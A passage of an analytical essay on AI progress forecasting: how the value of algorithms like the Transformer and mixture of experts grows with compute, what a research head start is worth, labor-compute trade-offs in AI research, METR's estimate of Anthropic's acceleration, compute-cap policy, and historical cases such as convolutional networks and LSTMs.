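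The function follows from the scaling curves of the two methods. A scaling curve shows how a model's loss, its error in predicting text, falls as training compute grows. It usually has roughly the form

loss = E + a × C^(−α)

where E is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, a sets the height of the curve, and α sets how steeply it falls. If E is the same for both methods, setting their losses equal gives

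f(C) = k × C^(α_new/α_old − 1)

where k is a constant. When the curves are equally steep, the exponent is zero and the new method has the same gain at every scale. When the new curve is steeper, the gain keeps growing.

The best-studied case is the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. It replaced the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time, whereas a Transformer can process a whole passage at once during training. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of small sizes. They measured α at 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for a modern Transformer. The gain therefore grows as C^0.39, and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 2.4. Their fitted curves imply roughly these gains:

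| Compute used to train the Transformer | Gain over the LSTM |
|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP | 6x |
| 10^17 FLOP | 40x |
| 10^19 FLOP | 200x |
| 10^22 FLOP | 3,000x |

Only the top row lies within the range where the experiments compare the two directly. The curves cross at about 10^13 FLOP, so a lab with no more compute than that would have had no reason to switch.

### Two changes behind most of the gains

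Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated. They first took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and replaced one component at a time with an older version. The original way of encoding word order raised the compute needed by 44%. An older activation function, which determines how each unit responds to its inputs, raised it by 17%, and changing the learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference. When they replaced four components at once, the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient as the older one, because the benefits overlap.

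At this small scale, all the tested changes introduced since the LSTM gave a combined gain of 7.9 times. Published estimates for other improvements, including better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens, brought the total to about 76 times. That left a factor of 290 to explain.

In the scaling experiments, a Transformer built with 2017 components had a slope of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's 0.093, so later refinements hardly changed how well the design scales. Most of the change in slope came from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer.

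The other large gain came from a better rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training data. Kaplan and colleagues published one rule in 2020, and Hoffmann and colleagues published another in 2022, known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained with it. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan's rule makes the model 5.4 times larger and uses 1.9 times as much data, while the Chinchilla rule makes the model 2.8 times larger and uses 3.5 times as much data. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the difference in performance from published formulas instead of running new experiments. By this calculation, the two rules perform nearly equally at 10^20 FLOP, but at 10^24 FLOP, switching to the Chinchilla rule is equivalent to having about 18 times as much compute.

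For the largest training runs of 2023, which they put at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the latest version of the paper gives these gains:

- Replacing the LSTM with a Transformer scaled by Kaplan's rule: 352x
- Changing from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's: 3.7x
- Improvements that help equally at every scale: 2.6x

Multiplied together, they come to about 3,360. The two scale-dependent changes contribute a factor of 1,309, or 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000 is 6.5 times as large as the total. Data improvements missing from the total or errors in the slopes could explain the difference.

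The totals differ between versions of the paper. The abstract for the 2026 ICML conference gives 6,930, and Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which James Tillman wrote in August 2026, quotes 21,400 for a period ending in 2025. The scale-dependent share differs much less between versions and is also close to 90% in the conference abstract.

Measured algorithmic progress can come from growth in compute rather than from new ideas. Suppose nobody had found anything new after the modern Transformer and compute had kept growing fourfold a year. The Transformer's gain over the LSTM would still have grown by a factor of 4^0.39, or about 1.7, every year. Someone measuring progress against the LSTM would therefore have reported rapid improvement, while someone measuring against the Transformer would have reported none.

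The NanoGPT speedrun offers a separate check on progress when scale stays fixed. Programmers compete to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a set loss in the least time on eight H100 chips. Gundlach's follow-up, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, finds that FLOP efficiency at this size improved by a factor of about 1.6 a year from 2019 to 2026, with the data held fixed. The earlier work implies almost the same rate, 1.58, for runs of 10^18 FLOP, a match Gundlach calls suspiciously close. None of the winning changes clearly helped more in larger models, and some helped slightly less. The typical improvement may therefore not depend much on scale, even if a few exceptional ones account for most of the gains at the frontier.

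### A long extrapolation

The weakest part of this account is that its experiments were much smaller than the models it describes. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17 FLOP, so estimating gains at frontier scale requires extending the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Over that range, a small error in a slope becomes a very large error in the total gain. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The LSTM and Chinchilla changes still accounted for most of it.

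LSTMs may also scale better than the measured slope indicates. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and much less time on large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might fall less far behind.

The experiments use a single dataset and leave out post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. Epoch AI thinks better data explains some recent progress more easily than scale dependence does, because models kept improving during a year when training compute grew little. The benefit of better data can also depend on scale. Forethought cites research suggesting that filtering out poor text helps small training runs but hurts very large ones, which would make an early filtering method less valuable over time.

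### Which other methods need scale

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, reviewed seven well-known improvements and sorted them by whether they help at every scale or mainly in large runs. The largest gains came mostly from the improvements that help mainly in large runs, which they call compute-dependent. They estimate gains of 20 to 50 times for the Transformer and 7 to 11 times for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token. Layer normalization and a newer way of encoding word order, which they call compute-independent, each gave a gain of about 1.7 times.

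They then tested some of these methods in models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters:

| Method | Gain in the 50M model | Gain in the 110M model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | 3.48x | 1.80x |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention | 0.52x | 0.96x |

The last two methods made training less efficient in the small model but barely did so in the larger one, consistent with their classification. Contrary to the classification, the supposedly compute-independent methods also lost much of their value as the model grew. Two nearby sizes can't establish a trend, and the runs stopped long before the models had finished learning. Training loss is also a poor test of multi-query attention, whose main benefit is faster text generation after training.

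Researchers can use a small training run to discover the value of a method that helps most at large scale. According to Sanderson and colleagues, the smaller of the two original Transformers used 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to match or beat an English-to-French translation system that had used 7.7 × 10^19. A training run of 10^26 FLOP is about 30 million times larger than the smaller Transformer's, so the inventors needed far less compute than is used today to see that their method worked well.

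The evidence on mixture of experts is stronger, because researchers have tested it across many sizes. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them, so it can have many more parameters without a matching increase in computation. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models and found that the mixture-of-experts advantage over an ordinary "dense" model grows with compute as a power law.

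Their formula predicted a gain of more than seven times at 10^22 FLOP. To check it, they trained a mixture-of-experts model, which uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model did slightly better with about a seventh of the compute. This supports the predicted gain at roughly one scale, but the evidence that the gain keeps growing with scale comes from the other runs.

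Other estimates differ widely. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) gives an example of a 40% compute saving at 10^20 FLOP, a gain of 1.7. Forethought takes a gain of 20 at the same compute from *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (2024). The two papers study different designs and may compare them against different dense models. In theory, the gain could grow with scale or stay roughly fixed. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions in which adding experts mainly lowers the scaling curve without making it steeper. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a fixed gain of about two, so if the gain grows with scale, they understated how much of past progress depended on scale.

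### Reinforcement learning

Nobody has published a similar function for reinforcement learning, although it has driven much of the recent progress. We have good reason to expect its benefits to depend somewhat on scale, because a model learns from its successes and so has to succeed sometimes. If it solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, nearly all the compute goes to failures, while a model that succeeds once in ten has plenty to learn from. Epoch AI thinks training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time.

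Experiments give mixed evidence on whether reinforcement learning works better at larger scale. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that models improve faster during reinforcement learning if they have first seen more text, and only slightly faster if they are larger. It also finds that reinforcement learning should get a larger share of the total budget as that budget grows. But in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters gained no more from reinforcement learning than one with 1 billion. Adding mathematical text to the smaller model's earlier training helped much more. Both models are small, so the result may not hold at the frontier.

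Reinforcement learning methods also differ in the level at which they stop improving. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits curves with a ceiling, a midpoint and a steepness, and uses the early part of a run to predict the rest. If an old method levels off below the score that a new one reaches, no amount of extra compute will get it to that score, so the compute-equivalent gain there has no finite value.

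Researchers also want to know whether reinforcement learning helps with unfamiliar tasks, and Forethought knows of no agreed way to measure that. Tillman would be surprised if this benefit did not depend on scale at all, but considers the evidence inconclusive.

### What the head start is worth

Suppose the safety team's January method has a gain of only 1.1 at first, and that its gain rises to 4 by the time training runs are a thousand times larger, which takes five years at fourfold growth a year. Between January and July, the method can bring a milestone forward by about 11 days. A gain of 4 would be worth about 159 days at the same rate of progress, but by the time the method reaches it, both histories have had the method for more than four years. Finding this important idea early therefore saves almost no time, because its gain is still small during the months when only one history has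 it.

This assumes that the commercial lab finds the method in July even though it helps so little at that point. If the lab overlooks it, the team's head start could last for years, and the early paper would matter more as the gain grew. Forethought's notes give a reason to doubt that labs would overlook such an idea for long. Careful tuning of the old method can hide a 10% improvement, but a fourfold improvement is hard to miss even in a clumsy test. Tillman imagines a world that had never discovered the Transformer. In that world, a very badly built one might by 2026 be 100 times better than an LSTM instead of 1,000 times better, and researchers would still notice.

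Growing compute therefore limits how long an idea that depends on scale is likely to stay undiscovered, and so limits how much a head start can achieve. It may also make other ideas useful that didn't help in smaller runs. Tillman concludes that trying to hold back algorithms while training runs keep growing would work less well than people had thought, and that capping the size of training runs would work better.

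However, a late discovery has a larger immediate effect. If nobody finds the method until it can multiply effective compute by four, the first lab to use it gets that whole gain at once, instead of a small benefit that grows over five years. A six-month head start at that point could make a milestone within those months arrive up to 159 days sooner. So a head start on a scale-dependent idea can matter a great deal if the hardware already exists and people have missed the idea, but it matters least when the idea comes long before the hardware.

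Researchers can't notice that an idea works at large scale until someone tries it at that scale, and labs can't test every unpromising method in an expensive run. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods may make small models worse while improving large ones, and labs could reject those for a long time.

### Measuring progress from year to year

If larger training runs inflate the measured value of algorithms, a lead in ideas is worth less than the earlier estimates suggest. Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argued in November 2026 that the inflation is probably small in the figures AI companies use. His main concern was a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself on fixed hardware. Forecasts of such an explosion often compare how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows, so they will be too optimistic if some of the measured improvement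 came from larger training runs.

The size of the error depends on how long ago the method was discovered. Davidson imagines that mixture of experts has a gain of 1.1 at discovery and 4 after compute has grown a thousandfold. Measuring across the whole period credits the algorithm with the entire increase in gain. If the gain follows a power law, it rises only from 1.1 to about 1.35 in a year when compute triples. In the next year's comparison, both models use mixture of experts, so any further increase in its gain counts as a benefit of compute.

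Davidson compares two years, also with made-up numbers. In 2025 a company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP. In 2026 it uses better algorithms and 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and it calculates that the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model. Dividing 10^26 by 3 × 10^25 gives an efficiency gain of about 3.3.

The company can remove the effect of the larger training run by using the 2026 algorithms to train a smaller model with 10^25 FLOP. Suppose the 2025 algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model. The gain is then a factor of 2.5, so the usual calculation overstated it by a third. Making such comparisons every few months shrinks the error further, because compute grows less between them.

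Davidson is guessing at how companies measure their progress, and he asks them to publish results for scaled-down models so that others can check whether he is right. His reply is also a weaker defense of estimates that cover a decade of models, because those include long periods when old ideas became more valuable as compute grew.

Even the small correction reduces the value of a head start. In Davidson's example, effective compute measured by the 2025 algorithms grows tenfold in a year. If algorithms provided a factor of 3.3, they account for 52% of that growth on a logarithmic scale, and a six-month lead across the whole frontier is initially worth 3.1 months. If new ideas alone provided a factor of 2.5, they account for 40%, and the lead is initially worth 2.4 months.

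## Compute as a limit on finding new ideas

An early idea can speed up the search for later ones if it reduces the compute that experiments need or gives researchers a more helpful AI model. How much it helps depends on what limits the search. Researchers who write code twice as fast gain little if they then have to wait for chips to run it.

### Labor and research compute

Tadepalli represents this with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

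speed of software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labor includes work by both people and AI systems. The exponents add up to one, so doubling both inputs doubles the speed. Doubling labor alone multiplies the speed by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, and doubling research compute alone multiplies it by 2^0.45, or about 1.37. More labor always helps, but a lab would need about 66 times as much labor to go ten times as fast with the same research compute.

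Greenblatt's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Redwood Research) is about one of Anthropic's models. It takes a fourfold labor acceleration to mean that AI helps as much as if every employee did everything four times faster, including thinking and sitting in meetings. By the formula, this would make software progress 2.1 times as fast. In July, METR (2026) guessed that speeding up researchers about 3.5 times would make research as a whole go twice as fast, and the formula gives the same answer.

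The formula can also be used to estimate the value of the extra ideas that an early method leads to. Suppose the method in the January paper halves the compute that every experiment needs. In the history with the early paper, researchers can run twice as many experiments on the same chips until July, so software progress is 37% faster, which adds up to nearly two months of extra research. The commercial lab then finds the method anyway, but the field keeps whatever it learned in the meantime. If research compute grows fourfold a year and labor stays constant, a milestone due three years after the paper comes about a week sooner. This estimate is generous, since a method that saves compute in training won't save compute in every experiment.

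### When extra labor stops helping

In Greenblatt's formula, enough labor could make progress as fast as anyone likes on today's chips. A more general formula, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, allows for a ceiling:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the speed of software progress, K is research compute and L is labor, all measured relative to today. The weight α sets the importance of compute, and ρ sets how easily labor and compute can replace each other. When ρ is zero, the formula becomes a product like Greenblatt's. When ρ is negative and labor grows without limit while K stays at 1, L^ρ approaches zero and Y approaches a ceiling of α^(1/ρ). If α is 0.5 and ρ is −0.2, that ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's pace.

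The table uses α = 0.5, as Forethought does, and keeps research compute fixed:

| ρ | Speed with 10x labor | Speed with 1,000x labor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2x | 32x | None |
| −0.1 | 3.0x | 18x | 1,024x |
| −0.2 | 2.8x | 10x | 32x |
| −0.4 | 2.4x | 4.9x | 6x |
| −1 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |

With ten times the labor, the speeds under a ceiling of six and a ceiling of a thousand differ by less than a factor of two. A lab whose AI systems do that much work will therefore find it hard to tell from its own progress which ceiling it faces.

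Economists' estimates of ρ for other industries mostly fall between about −1.2 and −0.15. Epoch AI has cited an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to −0.4, and argued that this value would be enough to stop a software intelligence explosion early.

If compute keeps growing, a ceiling makes a head start shrink faster. Extra chips add little when there is too little labor to use them well, but when labor is abundant, research speeds up almost in line with compute. At ρ = −0.2, 1% more research compute makes progress 0.5% faster with today's labor and 0.8% faster with a thousand times as much labor. If research compute grew fourfold in a year, research would speed up about threefold with the extra labor, compared with twofold today. A lead in ideas would then shrink to a third of its length in a year instead of half.

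### What AI companies' spending suggests

Researchers have tried to estimate how easily labor and compute can replace each other, using the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. The measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is below one and compute is fixed, extra labor can raise research output only up to a limit.

Compute became much cheaper over this period relative to researchers' wages. If labor and compute could hardly replace each other, companies would have kept using about the same amount of compute per employee, but they used far more. The resulting estimate of σ is 2.58 (with a standard error of 0.68 once uncertainty in the data is included), which implies no ceiling.

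But models also grew, so an experiment close in size to the largest training run needs far more compute than it did in 2016. A lab can have many more chips and still run no more of these experiments. When the same researchers counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, they estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.30. σ can't be negative in the model, but zero is well within the error. A σ of zero would mean that labor can't replace experiments, and that more AI researchers would add nothing without more chips.

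The researchers preferred the estimate based on near-frontier experiments, but they didn't change their views much because the data were so weak. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they multiplied each company's training compute by a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This almost fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, so the data could barely show companies responding to prices. They also pieced together many of the wages from job advertisements and similar sources. The low estimate is therefore weak evidence of how a lab would use a sudden abundance of AI labor.

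Forethought doubts that experiments close in size to the largest training runs are essential. Over the previous decade, the largest runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run considerably fewer of these experiments. Algorithmic progress didn't slow down as it would have if they were essential. Labs may be able to learn what they need from smaller runs, except about ideas that work only at large scale.

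Better algorithms also let a lab run more experiments with the same amount of compute. If a lab halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, it can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Forethought adds that labs need only one good route to better AI. If large experiments are the bottleneck, a lab with plenty of AI labor can put more of it into designing better experiments, stopping failures early, or building software around existing models.

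The economic estimates have other problems when applied to AI. They mostly come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied by about a factor of two, but a software intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of many thousands. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best one instead of its median one, and the median answer was six times faster.

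Forethought also considers a ceiling below ten times today's pace implausible, which would rule out most of the economic estimates. This argument is weaker because it rests on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help. Forethought acknowledges that a skeptic could accept a low ceiling.

Forethought's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, and that compute would probably not slow a software intelligence explosion until its later stages. Even so, the table shows a threefold difference in speed between the two ends of that range once labor has grown a thousandfold. In 2025, Forethought put the chance of such an explosion at 10–40%, defining it as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware.

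### If compute grows more slowly

Whitfill and colleagues make a much stronger assumption than any of the negative values in the table. In their main model, only experiments limit algorithmic progress, and extra labor from people or AI makes no difference:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

In the long run, algorithmic efficiency grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E, the compute used for experiments. Here λ is how strongly progress responds to E, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. The time horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, so if compute growth halved, it would double every 14 months.

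To check part of their model, they compared language models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose roughly linearly with training compute, with a similar slope in both families, though it leveled off somewhat for the largest models. This supports their assumption about what larger training runs achieve. The comparison can't show whether researchers need more compute to find better algorithms, because the models within each family were built with the same methods.

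They then used OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. In the resulting projection, AI systems that complete month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Requiring an 80% success rate extends the delay to seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. Such a slowdown is plausible if, as Epoch AI expects, total chip production eventually limits the leading labs.

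These dates extend a trend that ended in 2025, so recent acceleration would make them earlier in both histories. They also depend on the assumption about labor. When the same researchers add human labor to the model in an appendix, a slowdown in compute has the same effect only if hiring also slows, and large amounts of AI labor would weaken the effect further.

In other models, AI takes over research work gradually. As *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains, GATE and Davidson's Full Takeoff Model split AI software and hardware research into many tasks and forecast how much more effective compute it takes to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. Research input depends on the share of tasks AI has automated, the compute for experiments and the compute for running the AI workers. In these models, slower compute growth still holds research back, but automation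 can offset some of the loss.

### Anthropic's faster progress

Anthropic offers the best recent evidence of how much AI labor can do. METR studied the company's research for 11 weeks between August and October 2026, using internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a central estimate that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, measured by an internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

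*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's overall range for the speedup as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. Most of the tasks had clear right answers, so progress on messier work may have sped up less.

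METR credited AI assistance with 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

For AI labor alone to double the overall rate of progress, researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. In the example with sixfold algorithmic progress and fourfold growth in training compute, algorithms have to improve 2.8 times as fast. By Greenblatt's formula, this takes 6.5 times as much labor. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates four to nine times by similar reasoning.

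Cotra then raises the estimate to perhaps ten, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. Anthropic employees informally reported a speedup of about 12 times from internal models. This is close to Cotra's figure, but people can easily misjudge how long their work would have taken without AI.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short comments. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models didn't start improving faster until late 2025, when their pace increased by a similar factor. So Anthropic may simply have scaled up the same kind of training later.

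This fits METR's view that causes other than AI assistance mattered more at first. It conflicts with METR's conclusion about the following months, but METR's reasons for it are redacted. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's faster progress is mostly evidence about how a lab catches up on a method that another lab used first.

#### Tadepalli's reply

Tadepalli argues that METR gave too little credit to research compute. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models, but Anthropic may still have used much more compute for experiments.

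If AI makes research labor K times as productive and each additional unit of compute costs the same as the last, the most profitable response in Greenblatt's formula is to use K times as much research compute. Progress then becomes K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labor provides 55% of the gain and compute provides 45%.

Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR credits to AI. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, gives the result:

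- AI's direct effect on labor: 80% × 0.55 = 44%
- Additional research compute: 80% × 0.45 = 36%
- Other causes: 20%

With the extra compute, Anthropic would need only 2.8 times as much labor, rather than 6.5 times, to make algorithms improve 2.8 times as fast. Some comments from the company's employees support Tadepalli. One employee told METR that people could now "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked, and another said that code no longer held them back, only ideas and compute.

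The weakest assumption is that additional compute costs the same however much a lab uses. Anthropic has to outbid other users for scarce chips or take them away from training and customers. If the cost of the last unit rises in proportion to E^ε, the best response to a K-fold gain in labor is to increase research compute by a factor of only K^(0.55/(0.55 + ε)). Suppose that cost rises by 30% each time research compute doubles. AI labor then provides 67% of the gain that labor and compute produce together, or 54% of the whole acceleration.

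For AI labor to provide 80% of the combined gain, the cost of the last unit of compute would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling of compute. That seems steep, since market rental prices for AI chips had risen about 30% by May 2026. But Anthropic paid much more for short-term capacity than under its long-term contracts, and it used some of its new chips to serve customers, so the cost of adding research compute could be well above the rental price.

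Anthropic may also have moved compute into research too slowly. This would restore the 80% share only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the best adjustment. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe, because labs pay close attention to how they divide their compute.

A larger exponent for labor would also raise AI's share. But under Greenblatt's formula, a company gets the most from its budget by dividing it between labor and compute in proportion to their exponents. Epoch AI estimates that labs spend less on research staff than on research compute, which suggests that the exponent for labor is below 0.55.

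If labor and compute are harder to substitute for each other than in Greenblatt's formula, a lab has even more reason to expand them together. AI's share of the gain would then stay below 75% even if the cost of additional compute rose fourfold with each doubling.

Tadepalli makes a good case that research compute contributed substantially, but nobody outside Anthropic knows how much that compute grew. METR did not expect a serious shortage of compute for experiments in the coming year. That could mean AI labor had made compute less important, or, as Tadepalli thinks, that Anthropic could add more compute.

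Tadepalli's argument also implies another way an early idea can have a lasting effect. If the idea improves AI assistance early, a lab has reason to move chips into research early, so research input no longer depends only on the date. The lab may take the chips from customers, which costs revenue, or from rivals, which slows their research. In a history where the idea comes later, labs have the same reason to move chips once they have the same AI assistance. The lasting gain from the early move is the extra research done in the months between.

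### When AI speeds up its own improvement

A better AI model can help find the next improvement, which can then help find another. Progress keeps accelerating on fixed hardware only if this help grows faster than ideas get harder to find.

Let r be λ/β, the number of times algorithmic efficiency eventually doubles when research input doubles. Suppose AI does all the research and every doubling of efficiency doubles the whole research input, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. Replacing E with A in the equation for algorithmic progress gives

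growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

If r is above one, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last, and the result is a software intelligence explosion. If r equals one, efficiency grows at a steady rate, and if r is below one, each doubling takes longer than the last.

The threshold for r is higher if better algorithms provide more AI researchers but don't reduce the compute needed for experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling labor alone multiplies research input by only 2^0.55, so r has to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8. With a CES ceiling, additional AI labor eventually contributes almost nothing, and progress slows as ideas get harder to find.

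The example with sixfold algorithmic progress and fourfold growth in research compute gives an r of 1.79/1.39, or 1.29. That is enough for an explosion if experiments come to need less compute along with AI labor, but not otherwise. The true value may be lower, because labs also hired more researchers and because, as Davidson warned, some measured algorithmic progress comes from larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate was also below the threshold. Much therefore depends on whether researchers can keep learning what they need from experiments that take less compute as algorithms improve. If they have to test ideas in ever larger models, most of the compute savings disappear.

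#### What happens to a lead

In the simple model, a lead in time doesn't shrink during a software intelligence explosion on fixed hardware, and the lead in capability grows because each month brings more progress than the one before.

Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 20% less time than the last. If the trailing history's next doubling will take 12 months, a six-month lead makes the leading history's algorithms about 1.4 times as efficient. The ratio is almost five if that doubling will take three months, and about 500 if it will take six weeks. The growth has to end when researchers reach the limits of their hardware, and the trailing history can then catch up.

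New chips would still arrive during an explosion, but perhaps not fast enough to shrink the lead much. If the explosion lasts three months and research input from hardware grows fourfold a year, about 70% of the lead remains at the end. A ceiling on the speed of research would prolong the explosion and give new chips more time to shrink the lead.

A head start gained well before the explosion, however, can shrink before the explosion begins. If research input grows fourfold a year, a six-month lead across the whole frontier shrinks to about nine days over two years, and it stays at about nine days if an explosion begins then. In the same example, a nine-day lead gives a 1.5% efficiency advantage when the next doubling takes a year, and 15% when it takes six weeks. Powerful AI still arrives only about nine days sooner, but a company with a private nine-day lead over its rivals would see its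 advantage grow.

### Moving compute away from research

If experiments limit progress, a government could slow AI by limiting the compute used for research, without stopping chip production. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies disclose how they use their compute, have independent auditors check the figures, and move some of it from capabilities research to other work, such as serving customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.

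A simple calculation gives a similar figure. In one example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, so capping that share at 15% would reduce research compute by a factor of 4.3. If the company's total compute grows fourfold a year, research compute returns to its old level after about 12.5 months. While the cap stays in place, the company has about as much research compute as it would otherwise have had a year earlier.

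A lasting cap could have less effect if researchers learned more from each experiment, or if companies disguised capabilities research as something else. Serving more customers could also bring in money for more chips. Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to put a more durable policy in place.

A cap would also make existing leads in ideas last longer, even though it would slow AI progress overall. By Greenblatt's formula, cutting research compute by a factor of 4.3 while leaving labor unchanged makes research about half as fast. If the field was ten days ahead when the cap began, that lead would save about 19 days, the time needed to repeat the research under the cap.

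## What earlier head starts led to

If the argument is right, researchers who found an idea long before the hardware for it existed should have gained little time, and rivals should have closed most leads fairly quickly. The history of AI has several examples of both.

### Ideas that waited

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that an idea often succeeds because it suits existing chips and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Its main example is the convolutional network, which checks every part of an image for the same small patterns. Two other ideas from earlier sections, the LSTM and mixture of experts, also took decades to reach large-scale use.

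| Idea | First published | Large-scale use | Missing in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 1982 | 2012 | Parallel chips, labeled images, software, attention |
| LSTM | 1997 | 2015–2016 | Parallel chips, training data |
| Mixture of experts | 1991 | 2021–2024 | A way to run only a few experts, many linked chips, very large models |

Researchers had most of the parts of a modern convolutional network by 1989. That year, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained one with backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust each number in a network. Banks used a later version of the network to read checks in the 1990s. But larger networks need huge numbers of multiplications, and although a chip can do many of these at the same time, the processors of the time worked through instructions one after another.

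According to Hooker, some researchers argued in the early 1980s that neural networks needed massively parallel machines. Several teams built specialized computers over the next 15 years, but most of these machines suited the logic programs that then dominated AI, and there was no consumer market to fund better versions. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies had developed for video games and films, eventually provided the parallel hardware that neural networks needed. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, another team did the same task with four GPUs and two ordinary cores.

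In 2012, a convolutional network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. If someone had designed the convolutional network in 1977 instead of 1982, this breakthrough would probably still have come at about the same time, because it depended on GPUs, and gamers would have bought those on the same schedule.

GPUs account for only part of the wait. Researchers were already running neural networks on them in 2004. Over the next few years, Nvidia released software that made GPUs much easier to program, and the ImageNet project collected over a million labeled photographs. By about 2010 the pieces were available, and someone who had combined them then might have brought the breakthrough forward by a year or two. By comparison, the early start on the network's design saved almost no time.

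LeCun's head start was also more likely to lose its effect than one today would be. In the 1980s, an advance in neural networks had no effect on what chipmakers built. AI companies are now among chipmakers' most important customers, so an early idea can change how soon new hardware arrives, which LeCun's could not.

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM in 1997, and by 2000 Felix Gers and colleagues had added a gate that lets the network discard old information. Google adopted LSTMs for voice search in 2015, about 18 years after they were first published, and for translation in 2016. It used GPUs and far more recorded speech and translated text than researchers had in the 1990s. Less than a year after the change to Google Translate, other Google researchers published the Transformer, so the LSTM was the leading design for only a few years.

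Mixture of experts needed another idea as well as better hardware. The 1991 version ran every expert on every input, so it saved no computation. In 2017 Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google ran only a few experts at a time, in a model with up to 137 billion parameters. Google's GLaM followed in 2021 and the French company Mistral's Mixtral in 2023. Someone could have thought of running only a few experts much earlier, but they would have had little reason to do it while models were small.

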